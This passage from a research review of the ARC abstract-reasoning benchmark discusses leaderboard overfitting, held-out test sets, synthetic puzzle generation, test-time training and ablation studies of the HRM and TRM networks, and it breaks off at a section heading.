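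Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They considered an analyst who uses one data sample to answer a long series of questions and chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Classical statistics assumes that the analyst chose all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues proved that, even without this assumption, a number of questions exponential in the sample size can be answered with good accuracy. Their methods add noise to the answers, which makes it harder for the analyst to tune later questions to chance patterns in the sample.

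The exponential result has little practical use for a contest organizer because its algorithm would take far too long to run. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can handle many more than n² questions. For 100 tasks, n² is 10,000, but the theorem concerns large samples and doesn't set an exact limit for small ones.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied these ideas to contests, first showing how badly an ordinary leaderboard can fail. In their attack, a contestant who has to label items 0 or 1 submits many sets of random labels and keeps those that score at least 50%. These sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote among them agrees considerably more often. In their simulation of a contest with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, the attack strongly inflated the leaderboard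 score, while the labels for the other 8,000 items were still random guesses.

This attack would fail on ARC because random entries would all score zero, so the scores would give no basis for a vote. Scores become informative only once a contestant has a program that solves some tasks, which should keep the leak well below the theoretical worst case.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each entry's score with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the team sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. With a margin of five points, the team in the example would not have learned which of its changes had gained two points, so it could not have collected them.

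The Ladder keeps the error in the best reported score to the order of (log k / n)<sup>1/3</sup>, whatever contestants do. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). With k = 10,000 entries and n = 100 tasks, these bounds are 0.45 and 0.30. They leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough scale, but an error of 0.30 would be 30 percentage points. A better reporting rule can't make up for having so few tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

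### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Contestants seldom behave like the attacker in Blum and Hardt's simulation. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the standings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid entries, the ranking was almost the same as on the ordinary leaderboard, and they found little overfitting. They suggest that many contestants only use the leaderboard to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best, which is in effect the same check the Ladder makes.

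*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, covering 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle usually splits a hidden test set randomly in two, shows contestants their scores on one part during the contest, and ranks them on the other at the end. If contestants had adapted to the first part, their scores should drop on the second.

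Roelofs and colleagues mostly found no such drop. In most of the 34 contests they examined most closely, all of which measured plain accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was under two percentage points and was as likely to be positive as negative. The top tenth of entries showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically below one point, even in contests with tens of thousands of entries. They concluded that contestants found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially.

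*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites this work to argue that test-set reuse has done less harm than researchers feared. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its main examples include the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so they show that overfitting occurs but not how often.

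The reassuring result may not fully apply to ARC, because most of the contests in the study had thousands of test examples. Five of the 34 contests had unusually large gaps. In one, the organizers had not divided the data randomly. The other four had small test sets or, in one case, about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these contests as examples of adaptation, partly because the gap narrowed among the best entries. They also suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, a hundred times as many as ARC's private set has. But a small test set doesn't always lead to a large gap. One contest on the study's full list had 1,770 entries and only 50 examples in each part, and it was not among the five.

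### The same programs on two hidden sets

ARC Prize has published scores for a few programs on two hidden sets, which allows a more direct check. A program that gained much from feedback on one set should do worse on the other. In 2024, the private set supplied both the live standings and the final ranking, while the semi-private set was new and had given Kaggle contestants no feedback. In 2025, the semi-private set supplied the live standings and the private set decided the prizes.

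| Program | Set that gave feedback | Other hidden set | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 2020 | 20.6% | 17.0% | −3.6 | 5.5 |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | 56.0% | +2.5 | 7.0 |
| The ARChitects, 2025 | 16.94% | 16.53% | −0.4 | 4.8 |
| MindsAI, 2025 | 15.42% | 12.64% | −2.8 | 4.5 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo, 2025 | 11.94% | 6.53% | −5.4 | 3.7 |

The best evidence about the reused tasks comes from the ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest. Their program did slightly better on the fresh set than on the set already used in four contests. Wind's program did slightly worse on the fresh set, but in 2020 it had three attempts at each test input instead of two, which may account for part of the drop. With only 100 tasks in each set, either program could have gained several points from overfitting without the comparison revealing it, but a gain of 20 or 30 points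 would almost certainly have been visible.

The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. The live scores come from an undated list of standings published by Chollet and colleagues. The list does not include the eventual winner, NVARC, so it probably dates from before the end of the contest, and the teams may have submitted other programs later. All three scores fell, and Barbadillo's fell by almost half. Mild overfitting would produce drops like these, but none is larger than one and a half standard errors, and three programs tested on the same tasks may have shared the same bad luck. Giotto.ai led the list with 27.08% but was not among the five prizewinners. This doesn't show that its score collapsed, because a high-scoring team can be ineligible for a prize, as MindsAI was in 2024 when it had the highest score but chose not to publish its code.

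For 2026, Frieder gives one team's leaderboard scores as 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the final results, in which Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% and Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Neither source gives both a leaderboard score and a final score for the same program. But four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and teams saw no scores on those tasks during the contest, so tuning to the leaderboard can't be the main reason for results that high.

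### Separate sets for interim and final scores

Chollet and colleagues proposed the two-set arrangement and larger sets in their report on the 2024 contest. Each hidden set in ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, a small increase that reduces the standard error at a 30% success rate from 4.6 points to 4.2. Separating the sets matters much more, because under the old rules each of the 15,154 entries that Chollet and colleagues counted in the 2025 contest could have returned information about the tasks that decided the prizes.

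ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets out the same arrangement for 2026. According to Case and Danger, an entry runs on all 240 hidden tasks, but the live standings cover only the semi-private half. Teams may still overfit that half and inflate their live scores, but this no longer helps them win. The private tasks also decided the 2025 contest, so returning teams knew their earlier final scores. Those scores gave them far less feedback than thousands of scores they could act on before a deadline.

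ARC-AGI-2 also made score differences between its evaluation sets easier to interpret. Its designers sorted tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. On ARC-AGI-1, a drop in score between two sets could come from either overfitting or harder tasks.

An outside assessment rated ARC's precautions highly by the standards of the field. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 benchmarks with a system called BenchRisk. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users, such as letting developers run a test an unlimited number of times. They estimated how serious each one was and gave points for measures that reduce the risk. On longevity, or how well a benchmark stays reliable over time, the private version of ARC scored 52 out of 100. The only higher score was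 75, for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that shares at least one author with BenchRisk. The public version of ARC scored 9.

These ratings reflect expert judgements about a benchmark's documented practices. McGregor and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had overfitted the 100 tasks. The private version's high rating is due in large part to the secrecy of its test set. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers, but the 10,000 scores all came from the test set while it was secret.

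A second hidden set closes that leak, but a team can still raise its score on every set by training its program on hundreds of thousands of imitation puzzles.

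## Training on artificial ARC puzzles

In the 2020 contest, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, according to Chollet and colleagues. Neural networks usually learn a rule from thousands of examples, but a public ARC task has about three. Developers who wanted to use networks needed far more puzzles, so they wrote programs to generate them. They put their knowledge of ARC into training data rather than into a library of operations like Wind's.

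### RE-ARC: new examples of known puzzles

Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, which he had already solved by hand. A generator is a short program that makes new examples of the same puzzle. The one for the miniature fill-the-grid task, for instance, could set a height and width of up to 30 cells, put one coloured cell in a random place, and fill the output with its colour. Hodel named the collection RE-ARC, for "reverse-engineering".

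Hodel varied everything that a task's rule did not fix. For example, if the original examples all had the same grid size but the rule would work at any size, he dropped the restriction. The median generator has 40 lines of code, and every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples. To catch mistakes, he also wrote a verifier for each task, which computes the correct output from an input grid. Any example on which the generator and verifier disagree can be discarded.

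A few examples never fully determine a rule, so each generator reflects Hodel's interpretation of the task. He aimed for puzzles that most people could solve within three guesses after seeing only the originals.

However, RE-ARC has no new rules. Hodel distinguishes between solving harder examples of a familiar task and solving different tasks, and considers the second "much more relevant". Unlimited examples of the same 400 rules give direct practice only with familiar tasks, but each hidden ARC task has its own rule.

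### BARC: new puzzles from a language model

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out to generate new rules. They wrote a Python program, called a seed, for each of 100 of the public training tasks. A seed contains an English description of the puzzle, a function that turns an input into the right output, and a function that makes random inputs. The seeds share a library of code for common jobs such as detecting symmetries and picking out objects.

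A language model then combines several seed descriptions into a new one. Given seeds about falling objects and about finding the largest object, it might describe a puzzle in which only the largest object falls. A search finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one, and the language model uses them as examples when it writes code for the new puzzle. Running that code produces the grids.

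After training some models on these puzzles, Li and colleagues looked for training tasks the models still struggled with and wrote 60 more seeds to cover them. They generated 200,000 puzzles from the resulting 160 seeds. A larger collection of 400,000 adds the puzzles from their earlier experiments and 100,000 examples from RE-ARC.

Writing more seeds soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from the same seeds continued to help. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that a moderate number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. Using a stronger language model to write the descriptions also helped. A solver trained on 100,000 puzzles scored 26.5% on the public evaluation tasks when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, compared with 19.5% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

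Their solver, BARC, uses two differently trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. One copy writes a Python program to solve the puzzle, an approach Li and colleagues call induction. The other writes the output grid directly, which they call transduction. BARC uses the program's answer if the program reproduces the examples, and the direct answer otherwise. The two copies mostly solve different puzzles, so together they do much better than either does alone.

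The full system scored 56.75% on the public evaluation tasks but needed too much compute to run in the contest. A version that needed less compute scored 36.5% on those tasks and 19% on the private ones. Wind's program had a similar drop, but all of BARC's seeds came from the training tasks, so its drop is better evidence that the private tasks are harder. It isn't conclusive, because the training data for BARC's language models may have included the public tasks from the web.

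### Practising on the test puzzle

Teams train a model on artificial puzzles before the contest. Test-time training, which the team MindsAI pioneered on ARC in 2023, then adapts the model to each hidden puzzle. Because the test answer is unknown, this second stage has to train the model on something other than that answer.

A program can make practice puzzles from a task's worked examples. The miniature task has three, so the program can hide the output of one and use that example as the question, with the other two as examples. Repeating this for each example gives three practice puzzles with known answers.

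Augmentation turns these into many more. The program rotates or mirrors the whole puzzle, swaps colours throughout, or changes the order of the examples. A puzzle with four colours and three examples has eight orientations, 5,040 colour assignments and six example orders, which makes up to 241,920 versions. The model updates its weights on a small sample of them and then answers the real test. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, restore the original weights before the next puzzle.

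Augmentation also brings in knowledge about ARC. Rotating every grid of a puzzle about falling objects makes the objects move sideways, but the puzzle is still fair. Swapping colours works because ARC colours seldom mean anything by themselves. When a developer builds in these facts, the model doesn't have to discover them. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), which describes the ARChitects' method, treats augmentations as part of the solver's prior.

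### MindsAI and the ARChitects

MindsAI had the highest private score on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize lists the score as 55.5%, up from 33% at the end of 2023, while *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) gives the team's best private score as 58%. MindsAI's base model was LongT5, a language model that can relate every part of a puzzle to every other part before it starts writing the answer.

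They trained it on ordinary text, computer code and ARC-like puzzles from many sources. Some of their generators combine random operations from a DSL partly inspired by Wind's, and the model learns to name the operations and to produce the output. Other puzzles came from RE-ARC, ConceptARC, mathematical equations and cellular automata, which are grids that evolve by simple local rules. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI also trained on the public evaluation set.

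One group of generators made "repair" puzzles, in which part of a pattern is missing, to teach concepts such as symmetry. Training on these puzzles also gives a model an ARC-specific prior.

MindsAI's program solves several rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle, undoes the rotation or mirroring in each answer, and picks the most common one. A puzzle has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so correct answers are more likely to match.

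The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private tasks with NeMo-Minitron-8B, a language model from NVIDIA. They cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 symbols to 64, so that each grid cell is one symbol. In the version Franzen and colleagues described in 2025, training on RE-ARC took 98 hours on one high-end processor, and test-time training took 51 seconds per puzzle.

Their selection method has two stages. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen symbols gives the probability of the grid so far, and the search abandons any grid whose probability falls below 9%. At most 11 complete grids can stay above that limit, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The search runs on 16 augmented versions of the puzzle and finds about nine different candidates on average.

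The model then scores every candidate in 16 further versions, and the program multiplies the 16 probabilities. Suppose one answer gets 60% in one version and 2% in another, and a second answer gets 30% in both. The first has the higher average (31% against 30%), but the second has the higher product (9% against 1.2%). Multiplying therefore favours answers that get a reasonable probability in every version. On the public evaluation tasks, choosing by product solved 71.6% and choosing by average solved 66.6%.

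Franzen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for combining predictions. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a set of predicted probabilities is from the true one. If the program combines m predictions by taking their geometric mean and rescaling it to total one, the combined error is the average of the m errors plus log Z, where Z is the total before rescaling. Z is never greater than one, so log Z is never positive, and it becomes more negative as the predictions disagree more. Combining the predictions is therefore at least as good, on average, as picking one at random.

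### NVARC

NVARC, the 2025 winner, combined these methods with a new supply of puzzles. Team members Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, both of NVIDIA, generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles and used augmentation to expand them to 3.2 million, according to the description of NVARC's code. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open language model, with an improved version of the ARChitects' method, and added a version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network. ARC Prize (2025) calls the system "a synthetic-data-driven ensemble".

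It scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. One version of NVIDIA's announcement gives 27.64% for the public leaderboard. The 3.6-point difference is well within the noise for two sets of 120 tasks, so it is not evidence of overfitting to the leaderboard.

NVIDIA is candid about where the reasoning happened. Long chains of reasoning would not fit within the contest's time limit, so the team moved the complex reasoning into the production of puzzles, where larger models could do it beforehand. The final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". NVIDIA may have meant this as praise for an efficient design, but it is also a fair description of what critics object to. (Contest teams are not the only ones to train on such puzzles, as the dataset *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* shows.)

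### How much each part contributes

Several experiments compare the same model with and without test-time training. A few also vary the amount of artificial training data.

| Model | Training puzzles | Tested on (ARC-AGI-1) | Without test-time training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, direct answers | 200,000 | Public evaluation | 19.25% | 29.75% |
| Li and colleagues, direct answers | 400,000 | Public evaluation | 29.1% | 39.25% |
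| Cole and Osman, small | About a tenth of the full data | Private | 5% | 12% |
| Cole and Osman, large | About a tenth of the full data | Private | 18% | 26% |
| Cole and Osman, medium | Full data | Private | 13% | 39% |
| Franzen and colleagues, Llama 3B | RE-ARC | Public evaluation | 14.9% | 40.9% |
| Franzen and colleagues, NeMo 8B | RE-ARC | Public evaluation | 18.3% | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they kept the model the same. The larger collection added about ten points with or without test-time training, and test-time training added about ten points with either collection. But the larger collection also contained other kinds of puzzles, including RE-ARC, so its benefit may come from variety as well as size.

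Cole and Osman's results suggest a closer connection. All their figures in the table include voting. The large model, which had seen only a tenth of the data, beat the fully trained medium model without test-time training but fell well behind it with test-time training. Cole and Osman hypothesize that long training on puzzles settles the basic assumptions about ARC in the network's early layers, leaving more room to learn something new at test time. However, the models differ in both size and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training. A large model also needs more time for each update, which matters when a whole run may last only two hours.

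Franzen and colleagues' experiment shows how much of the score came from steps after the initial training. Their larger model solved 18.3% of the puzzles with fine-tuning alone. Test-time training added 26 points, and solving each puzzle in many versions, searching for candidates and selecting by product added another 27, bringing the total to 71.6%. The experiment did not vary the training data.

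*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, lists initial training on similar tasks among its method's crucial components. According to Li and colleagues, this team's system solved 47.1% of the public evaluation tasks on its own and 61.9% when combined with BARC's two models. The difference reflects both the effect of artificial puzzles and that of a second model that writes programs. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, the combined system scored 62.8% on public tasks and 47.5% on semi-private ones. This 15-point gap exceeds ARC Prize's limit of ten, though easier public tasks may account for part of it.

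All the models in these experiments had some training on ARC-like puzzles, so the experiments don't show what test-time training would achieve without any. They do show that artificial puzzles are useful by themselves. The lower-compute version of BARC's direct model scored 18% on the private tasks with no test-time training, about the same as Wind's program. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless wrote after the 2024 contest that no system that answers directly, without updating its weights at test time, scored above 11%.

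### Does practice make the hidden puzzles familiar?

Chollet's lookup table performs well once it holds enough examples, and critics can apply the same reasoning to ARC. If a developer trains a solver on several hundred thousand puzzles covering the kinds of rule ARC's designers tend to use, most hidden tasks will closely resemble a training puzzle. The solver can then interpolate by adjusting and blending rules it already knows. The grids are still new, but solving them no longer requires much of the ability ARC was supposed to measure.

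The ARChitects (Franzen and colleagues) have a similar worry. They trained their 2025 version only on RE-ARC to limit what they call "conceptual leakage", where the training data happen to include the same type of problem as an evaluation task, making the task much easier than its designers intended. They warn that other collections may contain such problems. The ARChitects were less strict with their 2024 contest entry, which Li and colleagues report benefited from BARC's data.

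There is also some evidence that solvers do best on the kinds of puzzles their generators capture well. Li and colleagues sorted the public evaluation tasks into five groups by how many people solved them. Their models did better than people on the hardest group and worse on the easiest. They infer that some rules are short in Python but hard for people to see, while people solve other puzzles effortlessly using prior knowledge that the Python generator doesn't capture. A solver with a general, humanlike ability to find rules would be less likely to fail on the puzzles people find easiest.

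Defenders can answer that nobody, including the people who wrote the generators, had seen the hidden tasks. In that sense the scores do reflect developer-aware generalization. That is a reply to an accusation of cheating, but it doesn't show how far the solvers had to generalize.

Test-time training provides a better defence. Cole and Osman's fully trained model solved only 5% of the private tasks without voting or test-time training. If its training had included near-copies of most hidden tasks, it should have solved many more. With both methods it solved 39%, and the only new information it used was the worked examples that every contestant receives. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by a team in the Kaggle contest, likewise justifies a further step at test time on the grounds that its training data lacks many ARC rules. Simple lookup cannot explain these results, but a solver that adjusts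 familiar rules to fit could produce them.

Another defence is that people practise too. An adult has spent decades sorting, stacking and counting things before seeing an ARC puzzle. Cole and Osman argue that training on puzzles gives a network the equivalent: core knowledge, a preference for simple rules, the habit of checking a rule against every example, and the knowledge that grids come in pairs of input and output. A network has to get these from somewhere, but people did not get them from ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that in ARC Prize's tests of ARC-AGI-2, each task was solved by at least two members of the public with no prior training. Unlike everyday experience, practice on repair puzzles prepares a solver for a particular exercise.

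Li and colleagues ask, "Are we cheating by training on 400k synthetic problems?" They answer that the real training data are the 160 seeds and that the machine generated the rest from them, a process they compare to dreaming. On this view, their system learns from very few examples but uses a lot of computing.

However, the figure of 160 is too low. The 400,000 puzzles include 100,000 from RE-ARC, for which Hodel had written 400 generators. The language model that wrote the descriptions also contributed, since replacing it with a stronger one raised the score by seven points. And even 160 seeds contain a lot of human work, because each one spells out the solution to a puzzle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system starts from knowledge that people encoded in the seeds and does not get better by solving new problems. They say it would be more compelling if the system discovered this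 knowledge for itself.

### The fall on ARC-AGI-2

If solvers interpolate between the puzzles they were trained on, their scores should fall sharply when the puzzles change. The ARChitects' 2024 program did score much lower on ARC-AGI-2.

But the score of Wind's program, which never trained on anything, collapsed too, and the two scores ended up about one task apart. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that leading language models also struggled to get past a few percent, even with far more computing power than the contest allowed. So the collapse was not limited to solvers that had trained on artificial puzzles, and it can't by itself show that such training was to blame.

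Vahdati and colleagues find that scores dropped by a factor of two to three for every type of system, and conclude that all of them have trouble combining rules. The best contest score fell by a factor within that range, from 55.5% in 2024 to 24.03% in 2025. But those two scores come from different programs, and when ARC Prize ran individual programs on both versions of the benchmark, their scores fell much further.

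ARC-AGI-2 is harder by design, which is part of the explanation, but difficulty seems to have increased much more for machines than for people. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. They give an average of 77% for the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, while Li and colleagues cite 60.2%. The comparison is rough because the groups and conditions differed, but on either figure people's average score fell by at most about a fifth.

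Combining rules would hurt a solver that relies on dense practice, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Suppose ARC puzzles draw on 100 basic concepts. There are 4,950 pairs of concepts, so 400,000 random puzzles with two concepts each would cover every pair about 80 times. There are 3.9 million groups of four, so 400,000 puzzles with four concepts each would cover at most about a tenth of them. A solver that had learned to combine concepts would not need to have seen each group before. The collapse therefore fits the charge that the solver only interpolates, but it equally fits a solver that can combine two rules and makes too many mistakes with four.

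Scores then recovered as teams adapted to the new version. NVARC added 103,000 new puzzles to the ARChitects' method and reached 24.03%. That score is consistent with the puzzles contributing much of the gain, but NVARC also used a different language model and a second type of network. The ARChitects reached 16.53% in 2025 with a redesigned model, and Chollet and colleagues attribute the improvement to its architecture. How much of the recovery came from new puzzles is therefore unclear. The far higher scores of 2026 came from programs built around stronger language models.

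The language models also make it hard to tell what a solver learned from artificial puzzles, because they have already been trained on enormous amounts of text and code. A network trained from random weights on only ARC-style puzzles has no such prior knowledge.

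## Small networks trained only on ARC-style puzzles

Two networks that started from random weights and trained only on ARC-style puzzles drew wide attention in 2025 because they outscored some far larger commercial language models on ARC-AGI-1. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) came first, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified it. Their developers credited the architecture, the way each network arranges its computations. Later tests showed that most of HRM's score came from its training procedure, and that both networks rely on a learned label for each puzzle, so they can only attempt puzzles they have trained on.

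### How HRM and TRM work

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, or adjustable weights. Most of its developers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM has two modules, loosely inspired by brain regions that work at different speeds. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once using the fast module's result, which gives the fast module a new starting point. After two such cycles, HRM produces a whole output grid at once, without writing out any reasoning.

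An outer loop feeds the network's internal state back in for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares every attempt with the correct grid and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve unfinished answers. A learned signal can end the loop early.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, TRM, which has 7 million parameters. TRM keeps track of the question x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z. It updates the notes six times and then the answer once:

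z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z)

TRM goes through this sequence three times per attempt and, like HRM, makes up to 16 attempts. Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped HRM's training shortcut of learning from only the last two of its six internal steps. Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a theorem about networks whose state has stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM's state is still changing when it reaches those two steps. Learning from the full sequence raised TRM's accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Most of the comparisons in *Less is More* use Sudoku, however, so they don't show which changes help on ARC.

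For ARC-AGI-1, both networks trained on 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC, and the worked examples of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The developers then tested both networks on those evaluation tasks, whose test answers had been withheld from training. The developers made up to 1,000 augmented copies of each task. At test time the network answered every copy, and a vote among its answers decided the final one. When Wang and colleagues say that HRM needs only about 1,000 training examples, they are not counting these copies.

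| | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network in Wang and colleagues' comparison | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

Wang and colleagues emphasised that HRM, with 40.3%, had beaten OpenAI's o3-mini-high, with 34.5%. They took the o3-mini-high figure from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which normally ranks models by their scores on hidden tasks, while HRM's score comes from public tasks.

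Neither design is specific to ARC. Separately trained versions of HRM solved 55% of the hard Sudoku puzzles and 74.5% of a set of large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none. But the best design varied with the benchmark. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes and only 29.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

### ARC Prize's tests of HRM

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize gives its score on the public tasks as 41%. It called the nine-point drop "on the high side of normal variation" and reasoned that a program overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The drop is about 1.7 standard errors, and the public tasks may have been easier, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. However, the drop weakens the comparison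 with o3-mini-high, whose 34.5% is slightly above HRM's semi-private score.

On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or about two tasks out of 120. ARC Prize did not consider this meaningful progress.

ARC Prize then changed parts of HRM in turn to see which ones mattered, using the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
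| Allow two attempts in the outer loop instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight attempts instead of one | Doubles |
| Leave out the 400 training tasks and ConceptARC | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 augmented copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |
| Make 30 copies | Within 4% of the maximum |

The ordinary network was a transformer, the standard design behind language models. It scored close to HRM even though ARC Prize had not tuned its settings and HRM used more computing power. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM scored roughly twice as high as a transformer, but their comparison appears to have added the two modules and the outer loop at the same time. When ARC Prize kept the loop in both systems, most of the difference disappeared.

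The loop matters mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 attempts but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one attempt. Similarly, cutting the number of augmented copies lowered the score more in training than in the final vote.

These results correct the explanation for HRM's score, but they aren't by themselves evidence of benchmark-specific engineering. A refinement loop encodes nothing specific to ARC, and ARC Prize notes that the earlier Universal Transformer already had one.

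In the experiment with fewer training tasks, HRM was trained on only the worked examples of the 400 evaluation tasks and still solved 31% of them. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". This wording could mislead, since HRM never saw the test answers and ARC Prize says explicitly that there was no leak. HRM stores in its weights a rule that fits a puzzle's examples, and it still has to apply that rule to a new grid.

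### Why a label ties a network to known puzzles

HRM's developers split each task into separate pairs of grids. The network never receives a whole task, only one input grid and a label that identifies the task and the augmentation applied to it.

In the miniature fill-the-grid task, for instance, the test input is a grid with an 8 in one corner. The grid doesn't show whether to fill it, mirror it or move the coloured cell. A language model would have the three worked examples in its prompt, but HRM gets only the label with the grid. The label is a list of 512 numbers that mean nothing at first. Whenever the network gets one of the task's examples wrong, training adjusts these numbers along with the weights that all puzzles share. Eventually the label comes to stand for "fill the grid", and the network produces the right output from the label and the input together.

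A new puzzle has no label, and if a developer added one, its numbers would be meaningless until the network had trained on the puzzle's examples. *How to Train Your HRM* takes this requirement as given and studies how best to divide the work between training in advance, fine-tuning on all the test puzzles, and fitting a specialised copy of the network to each one.

A finished HRM network cannot attempt unfamiliar puzzles, so ARC Prize could not test the network that Wang and colleagues had trained on its hidden tasks. It had to include those tasks' worked examples in a new training run, which took more than nine hours and cost $148.50 including the test. The 32% therefore measures how well HRM's training procedure works on unfamiliar puzzles.

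ARC Prize also describes this approach favourably, as training that turns the weights into a program for solving the task. On this view, HRM resembles program search, except that it gradually adjusts weights instead of trying combinations of commands.

The labels also make the networks larger than their advertised sizes. If each of 960 tasks has 1,000 copies and each copy has its own label of 512 numbers, the table of labels holds about 490 million numbers, about 70 times TRM's 7 million parameters. The network uses only one label at a time, so 7 million is a fair measure of the parameters that all tasks share, but training has to set every number in the table.

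HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared labels with the more usual method of showing the network a puzzle's other examples. They said that showing examples worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that labels worked much better with ARC's small set of puzzles. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison. If the developers are right, the labels are an adaptation to the benchmark's small size, and a developer with more data would have less reason to use them.

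### Changing TRM's labels

TRM uses the same kind of labels. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the labels are wrong. They ran a trained TRM released by ARC Prize on the 400 public evaluation tasks, allowing one answer per test input.

| Label | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Vote over 1,000 augmented copies | 40.00% |
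| Correct | One attempt at the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| The same "blank" label for every puzzle | Vote over 1,000 copies | 0.00% |
| A random wrong label | Vote over 1,000 copies | 0.00% |

The two zeros do not show that TRM had memorised any answers. A wrong label gives the network the rule of a different puzzle, much like giving a person the test grid with another puzzle's examples, so failure is the expected result. The zeros do confirm that this network gets the rule from the label and cannot infer it from the grid. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label may work as a key that retrieves a stored program, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal workings.

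They also write that the labels of the evaluation puzzles do not overlap with the training labels. They must mean the labels of the 400 public training tasks, because the network must have trained on the evaluation labels too. Otherwise, the correct ones would have worked no better than random ones.

Voting accounts for 10.75 of TRM's 40 points. It is practical because the network takes only 32 milliseconds per attempt, so a thousand attempts take about half a minute. In the same study, a language model with 8 billion parameters needed over four seconds per attempt.

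TRM's recursion contributed little at test time. In a separate run, the network solved 38.25% of the tasks after its first step and 40.50% after its last. As with HRM's loop, repeated steps may still matter in training. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only one trained network, which used four recursive steps, while the strongest version in *Less is More* used six. They caution that other versions may behave differently.

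### Vakde's 67-cent transformer

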